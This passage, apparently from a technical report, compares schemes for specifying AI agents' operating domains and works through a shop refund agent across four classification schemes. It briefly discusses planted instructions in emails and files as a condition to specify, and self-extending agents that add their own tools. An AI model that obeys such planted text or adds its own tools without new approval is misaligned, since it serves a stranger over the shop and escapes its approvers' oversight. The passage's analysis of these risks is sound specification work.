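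Ricci and colleagues got agents from three programming platforms to work in the same workspaces, which is good evidence that programmers can build with these categories. But nobody designed the categories to cover the conditions for safe use, so this isn't evidence that they do.

### Describing the environment by its properties

The standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes an environment by a short list of properties that apply to it as a whole, without sorting its contents. The table applies these properties to the charity's agent, which summarises a saved copy of the folder, and to the travel agent, which books on a live site.

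| Property | Meaning | Summarising a saved copy | Booking on a live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observable | The agent can perceive everything relevant to its choice | Yes, if it can open every file | No, it cannot see who else wants the seat |
| Single-agent | Nobody else's success depends on what the agent does | Yes, unless someone planted text before the copy | No, buyers compete for seats |
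| Deterministic | The present state and the agent's action fix the next state | Yes, since reading changes nothing | No, a payment may fail |
| Episodic | Earlier actions do not affect later ones | Mostly, if it reads each file separately | No, the flight limits the choice of hotel |
| Static | Nothing changes while the agent is deciding | Yes | No, seats sell in the meantime |
| Discrete | States and actions take separate values | Yes | Mostly, though time is continuous |
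| Known | The agent or its designer knows what actions lead to | Yes | Partly, until the site changes |

Russell and Norvig describe an environment by its properties instead of sorting its conditions under headings, so no condition can fall under two headings. The property "static" also takes account of the agent's speed, which the vehicle definition of scenery does not. For example, a fare that changes every 30 seconds usually stays the same while a fast model decides but changes while a slow one does. Russell and Norvig also give a useful test for other agents, which is whether the other party's behaviour is best described as pursuing something that depends on what the agent does. An attacker who planted text last month passes this test even if he never returns, so a saved copy can be static and still contain an opponent.

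Most of the "no" answers suggest a familiar precaution, such as rereading a price before paying, but someone reading a specification would learn little else from them. Taxi driving, one of the textbook's own examples, is difficult on every property except the last, since drivers mostly know how roads work. By these properties, booking a flight differs from driving a taxi mainly in being more discrete. Two booking sites would also get identical rows if one replied in a second and the other in 25 seconds, although the travel agent might meet its deadline only on the first. A monitoring program cannot stop the agent when the environment becomes "too dynamic" unless it has a number to compare against. The properties would be more useful if they were applied to individual resources, because "changes while the agent is deciding" can then lead to a rule about that resource.

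### An ODD of utility and context

The limits in a vehicle's ODD usually apply however well the vehicle needs to perform on a given day. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* makes the required performance part of the definition. The ODD of a system S is a set of working points (u, c), where u is the utility the system provides and c is the context in which it provides it:

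ODD_S = {(u, c) : (u, c) satisfies R, B and C, with u ∈ U and c ∈ C}

R stands for the requirements, B for the constraints on the design, C for the contexts the engineers built the system for, and U for the possible levels of utility.

The example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send readings by radio. It can deliver 30 packets a second in light interference but only 10 in the heaviest interference it can handle. A demand for 20 packets a second is therefore inside the ODD in light interference but outside it in the heaviest. The sensors also have three power settings. The batteries last five to eight years at the lowest setting and one to three at the highest. Sending five packets a second takes only the lowest setting in light interference but the highest in heavy interference. Each setting covers part of the ODD, and together the three cover all of it.

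The same definition would suit an agent that can switch between two models. Suppose the travel agent again has three minutes for six steps. With a large model that computes for 12 seconds a step, services can take up to 18 seconds to reply. With a small model that computes for four seconds, they can take up to 26. Suppose also that the large model gets 98% of bookings right and the small one 93%. A service that takes 22 seconds is then outside the ODD if a customer needs 95% of bookings to be right, but inside it if she accepts 90%, because the agent can use the small model.

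A vehicle checklist has no good place for this trade-off, which in the charity's folder would let the specifier demand more of a deletion than of a summary. But c is a single undivided context with no heading for pop-ups, so a reader cannot look up whether the agent handles them, and the specifier may forget to test them. A single value of u can also hide the difference between finishing late and deleting the only copy of a contract. The specifier could forbid the deletion through the constraints, but she would then be back to writing a list of conditions without categories to help her.

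According to the paper, engineers often cannot define the ODD of a real system completely, and tests provide evidence only for the parts they cover. Some regions remain unexplored, and engineers may not know that others exist. A diagram that shows the ODD with a sharp boundary would therefore give readers too much confidence.

Its larger proposal, which it calls partly speculative, is for systems that extend their own ODD. When conditions fall outside the design, the system would search a catalogue for a new software module, try it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and install it. An agent would do the equivalent by finding and adding its own tools. Unless each extension needed a new approval, anyone who had approved the old specification would be relying on a document that no longer described the system.

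### An ODD with probabilities

An ordinary ODD lists the permitted conditions but not how often each one occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026, uses the example of a program that tells dogs from cats to show why frequency matters. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see 90.7% accuracy. A checklist would not have revealed these differences, because both testers covered both animals.

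The proposed remedy is to divide the ODD into classes, such as "black dog with a long snout", until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Engineers give each class a probability, draw test cases at random according to those probabilities, and use ordinary statistics to calculate how many they need. Estimating a failure rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,540 cases.

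A realistic ODD has too many classes for anyone to enter every probability by hand. Engineers therefore specify only how common each value is and how the values depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Dependence can make a combination much more common. Suppose a booking site is slow 5% of the time and the person who approves payments is away 5% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 0.25% of the time. If both happen on public holidays, they could coincide up to 5% of the time, 20 times as often.

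The method's main example is an automatic train. It replaces the layers used for cars with areas that can influence one another, such as weather, track and actors. The headings still resemble the vehicle categories, and the method keeps the tree because it needs a structure without loops, but it drops the assumption that engineers can describe each branch separately.

For software agents, an ODD with probabilities would help most in fault tests, where researchers have used very different mixes of timeouts, refusals and altered data. The ODD would make the mix explicit, and engineers could reweight old results for a new mix. For example, if an agent fails 2% of tasks when services are fast and 30% when they are very slow, it fails 3.4% of all tasks if 5% of them involve very slow services, and 10.4% if 30% do.

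A reader loses the clear line between allowed and forbidden. If one traveller in 1,000 writes in a language that the agent always misreads, the agent can fail all of those travellers and still meet an overall target of 99%. The paper illustrates this danger with a detector for people on railway tracks that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. With equal numbers of each, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement even though dark-skinned people face 200 times the risk. Requiring the target for each group separately solves this, but only for groups that somebody has thought to name, so the specifier still needs categories that prompt her to think of them.

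The method suits attackers badly because they adapt, so the frequency of an attack is not a stable property of the environment. A specifier could treat attacks as she would the groups on the railway, and report how often the agent fails when attacked. She would not have to guess how often attacks happen, but she would still have to choose which ones to test.

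## One refund agent described under four schemes

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen equipment uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer asks for a refund in a chat, the agent reads the order in the shop's database, checks the courier's website to see whether the returned parcel has arrived, compares the request with the returns policy, and pays through a payment company. A supervisor approves refunds above £100. If a customer reports an injury, the agent passes the case to a member of staff.

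The payment company normally replies within 2 seconds and accepts at most 60 calls a minute from the shop. The agent stops after 40 steps on any one request. It also reads the shop's email, and some messages contain instructions addressed to it. Some customers have another company's agent handle the whole matter with the shop.

### Sixteen conditions in one table

The table places sixteen conditions under four schemes: the three categories of ISO 34503, Khlaaf's categories for assessing AI risk, Bensalem and colleagues' dimensions for language-model agents, and the division into agents, artifacts and workspaces. Nobody designed these schemes for refunds, so every placement is an inference.

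A condition has one place if only one category covers it, either in its definition or in an entry listed under it, and several places if more than one category does. "Loosely" marks a placement that stretches the definition, such as treating a customer in a chat as "occupancy". The ISO column uses the 2023 wording because BSI (2025) has turned PAS 1883 into guidance on applying the ISO standard. ISO's remainder clause counts only where no other category fits.

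| Condition | ISO | Khlaaf | Bensalem and colleagues | Agents, artifacts and workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database format | Scenery | Vector | Physical or perceptual | Artifact |
| Courier's website | Scenery | Vector | Physical or perceptual | Artifact |
| Returns policy text | Scenery | Vector | Perceptual or governance | Artifact |
| Payment latency under 2 seconds | Scenery or environmental | Vector (loosely) | Physical (loosely) | Artifact (loosely) |
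| Limit of 60 calls a minute | Scenery or dynamic | Vector (loosely) | Contextual or governance | Artifact |
| Payment outage | Scenery or environmental | Vector (loosely) | Physical (loosely) | Artifact (loosely) |
| Customer in the chat | Dynamic | Users | Contextual (loosely) | Agent (loosely) |
| Email containing instructions | Scenery or dynamic | Vector | Perceptual or governance | Agent or artifact |
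| Another company's agent | Dynamic | None | None | Agent |
| Supervisor who approves larger refunds | Dynamic (loosely) | Users | Governance or social | Agent (loosely) |
| £100 refund limit | Dynamic (loosely) | Assets (loosely) | None | Artifact or workspace |
| 40-step limit | Dynamic (loosely) | None | None | None |
| Model version | None | Vector | None | None |
| Refunds allowed, injury claims excluded | None | Application | None | Agent (loosely) |
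| Customer's country | Scenery or dynamic | Users or protected characteristics | Governance | None |
| Live system or test copy | Environmental (loosely) | Vector (loosely) | None | Workspace |
| **Conditions with one place** | 9 (4 loosely) | 13 (5 loosely) | 4 (3 loosely) | 11 (5 loosely) |
| **Conditions with several places** | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| **Conditions with no place** | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Khlaaf's scheme gives more conditions a single place than the other schemes do, but it puts nine of the thirteen under vector. That category includes a database format, a payment outage, a planted instruction and a model version, which need four different checks, so it does little to help an engineer check a condition. The comparison is a little unfair to Khlaaf, because she designed the categories for a hazard table, where overlaps are harmless.

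ISO's categories have a similar but smaller problem. Dynamic elements include the customer and the other company's agent, but also the 40-step limit, which needs a different kind of check. The environmental conditions category is nearly empty, because latency and outages could equally be scenery. The only condition that fits nowhere else is whether the system is live, and it qualifies under the remainder clause.

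The customer in the chat is the only condition that has one place in each of the four schemes. The 40-step limit and the model version fit worst, since three of the four schemes have no place for them.

### Three conditions of one payment service

Latency, the call limit and an outage all concern the same payment company, but their entries in the table differ. Under ISO, latency is an environmental condition if it counts as connectivity, but scenery if it counts as a defect of one service. An outage could likewise be an environmental condition, like a lost signal, or scenery, like a closed bridge. The call limit resembles a speed limit sign, which is scenery, but it also restricts the agent's own speed, which is a dynamic element.

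The artifact model is more precise about the call limit. Omicini and colleagues say an artifact should offer three kinds of information to an agent that can reason about it. The function description gives the artifact's purpose. The operating instructions give the sequences of actions the agent may perform. The usage interface lists each operation with its name, inputs and possible outcomes. A limit of 60 calls a minute restricts the sequence of actions, so it belongs in the operating instructions.

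Latency has no such entry because the usage interface covers what an operation returns, not how long it takes. An outage is only slightly easier to place. The interface can record whether an operation failed and why, but a payment service that is down may not report anything.

These placements apply to the payment service, not to the tool the agent uses to call it. Bădică and colleagues warn that treating a language model's tools as artifacts would be a significant oversimplification, because artifacts persist and have an identity and observable properties, while developers generally do not model tools that way. The refund agent's tool may do no more than send a request and return the reply, so the specification should also name the payment company's own record of refunds, which the agent needs if a reply gets lost.

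### Messages and the people behind them

Only Khlaaf's scheme puts the email containing instructions in a single category. She describes the vector as an attack surface, which directly covers a malicious email.

In the artifact model, the email could belong to either of two categories. *Agents & Artifacts*, a set of lecture slides by Omicini, distinguishes agents, which speak with one another, from artifacts, which agents use. The refund agent uses its mailbox, while the email's sender speaks to the agent. An agent in this model controls its own actions. A language-model agent that obeys a stranger's email does not meet that definition, because the stranger is operating it much as it operates the mailbox.

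The customer and the supervisor fit the artifact model only loosely, because its agents are computational entities and these two are people. A stricter reader would move both to "none", leaving nine conditions with one place and five with none. ISO's placement of the supervisor is also disputable. She is an actor who can intervene during the task, which matches the definition of a dynamic element, but her role resembles a driver's, and PAS 1883 leaves the human driver out of the ODD.

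Two schemes have no place for the other company's agent. In Khlaaf's scheme, users are people, so the agent's owner could be a user but the agent could not. Bensalem and colleagues could count the agent as an occupant of the environment, but their architecture covers only single agents. The shop would need its own way to confirm that a customer had asked the other agent to claim the refund.

### Limits on the agent itself

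The count for Bensalem and colleagues makes their architecture look less complete than it is, because three of the six conditions without a place in the five dimensions have one elsewhere. The architecture's user layer works out "caps", which are numerical limits, and "zones", which exclude places, periods or types of task. The £100 refund limit could be a cap, although the paper's own examples are physical quantities such as speed and force. Injury claims could be a zone. The 40-step limit could set the longest stretch of work before a checkpoint, which is part of the autonomy envelope. Counting these three would give seven conditions with one place, six with several and three with none.

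The architecture also combines limits from different layers by applying the lowest cap and excluding every zone that any layer excludes. Suppose the shop allows refunds of up to £100, but the operational layer lowers the cap to £40 whenever the courier's website is down, because the agent can't confirm that the parcel came back. During an outage, a customer who returned a £70 pan would have to wait until the website was working again or a person handled the refund. ISO's scheme could record both limits, but Bensalem and colleagues also specify which one applies.

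In the artifact model, the shop could build its £100 limit into the payment service's interface, which would reject a request for £101, or into the rules for the agent's role in the workspace. Omicini points out that artifacts constrain agents as well as helping them. For example, a printer driver lets an agent print, but only through certain well-defined patterns of interaction. Wherever the shop puts the limit, two refunds of £60 on the same order would pass unless the limit applied to the order as a whole.

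*Towards Jacamo-rest* (2020) describes a later model, based on the same ideas, that adds an organisation dimension alongside agents and their environment. Agents can adopt roles in the organisation. The supervisor's authority to approve refunds, and the agent's lack of it, would fit better under organisation than under any of the original three headings.

Only Khlaaf's scheme has a place for the model version, because its vector category includes the trained model. Bensalem and colleagues treat the model as a fixed black box. If the shop replaced the model, the checks would keep the same structure, but the shop would have to re-estimate each layer's success rate from new runs. This is another reason to use the model version to identify the system instead of listing it as a condition.

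Only the artifact model has a clear place for whether the system is live. In *Towards Jacamo-rest*, workspaces are virtual boundaries that an agent must enter to observe what is inside. The live shop and its test copy would be two workspaces, and the specification would name the one the agent may enter. Bensalem and colleagues define the possible states of the world as those the agent could reach during deployment, which appears to exclude a test copy.

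### Two conditions whose check depends on the category

The customer's country shows most clearly how the choice of category changes what an engineer does. Under governance or scenery, the country is an area with its own rules, so before each refund the agent checks the delivery address against a list of countries on which the shop has taken legal advice. If the country is not on the list, a member of staff handles the claim.

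Khlaaf's protected characteristics include language and national origin, and she recommends extending them to geographical and cultural contexts. An engineer who classifies country as one of these characteristics would check whether the agent treats similar customers from different countries alike. Suppose Ireland and Poland are both on the list, but the agent pays 95% of valid claims from Ireland and only 80% from Poland because it misreads some couriers' notes in Polish. Every claim passes the check against the list, and a single refund can't reveal the gap, but about a hundred valid claims from each country usually would.

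Comparing customers can also miss problems that the list would catch. If the shop gives everyone 14 days to return a pan, it treats all customers alike, even if one country's law requires 30. An engineer therefore needs both checks, but each category suggests only one. ISO's dynamic elements suggest another, because a customer may order from Ireland and write from Poland, and the agent may have to ask her which address applies.

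An engineer's checks on the returns policy text also depend on how a scheme classifies it. If the scheme classifies it as scenery, an artifact or something the agent perceives, she treats it as a document and checks that the agent can read it and has the current version. If it is part of governance, she treats it as a rule and checks that each refund follows it.

Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 on a Monday, but the agent still uses a copy of the policy saved the week before. The agent then refunds a pan that a customer bought the next day and returned after 20 days. Comparing the saved copy with the live page would reveal the mistake, but checking the refund against the rule would miss it if the checking program used the same old copy. The user layer of Bensalem and colleagues could miss the mistake this way because it relies on stored policies.

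Suppose the agent has the current page but counts the 14 days from the day the parcel was returned instead of the day it was delivered. The document check passes, and only the comparison with the rule reveals the error. An engineer who knew only that the policy was classed as scenery might never make that comparison.

### Would someone else get the same counts?

The counts depend heavily on which conditions are listed. Adding five more couriers' websites would raise the number of conditions with one place in ISO's scheme from 9 to 14, and the number with several places in Bensalem and colleagues' scheme from 6 to 11, without any change to the schemes. The sixteen conditions also include several known to fit the vehicle categories badly, such as the model version and the type of task. A list drawn from a real agent's incident records might make ISO's scheme look better, or worse if most incidents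 involved slow services.

The counts also depend on judgement. Without the loose placements, the number of conditions with one place falls to 5 for ISO, 8 for Khlaaf, 1 for Bensalem and colleagues, and 6 for the artifact model. The schemes stay in the same order, but ISO is then only one condition behind the artifact model, so a single disputed placement could erase the difference.

Two engineers who had not seen the table could test the judgements. Each would get the published definitions and the sixteen conditions in random order, and would independently choose the best category for each condition, or "none". Both would also need the same description of the shop, since an engineer who thought the shop had set the call limit itself would reasonably put it in a different category.

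The share of matching answers is a misleading measure, because two people who put most conditions under vector will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of conditions on which the two engineers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

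Suppose the engineers agree on 11 of the 16 conditions under both ISO's scheme and Khlaaf's. Under ISO's, one engineer uses scenery five times, environmental conditions three times, dynamic elements six times and "none" twice, and the other uses them four, four, six and two times. Chance agreement is then 28%, and kappa is 0.57. Under Khlaaf's, both engineers use vector ten times, users twice, and "none" and each of the other three categories once. Chance agreement is 42%, and kappa is 0.46.

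Sixteen conditions are too few to separate those two results, since an approximate 95% interval around the 0.57 runs from 0.25 to 0.88. A serious test would need a hundred conditions or more, preferably collected by someone who did not know the schemes. The engineers should also write down how they would check each condition. They might put the returns policy in the same category but propose different checks, in which case the policy would have a single place in the scheme but the category would not have helped either engineer.
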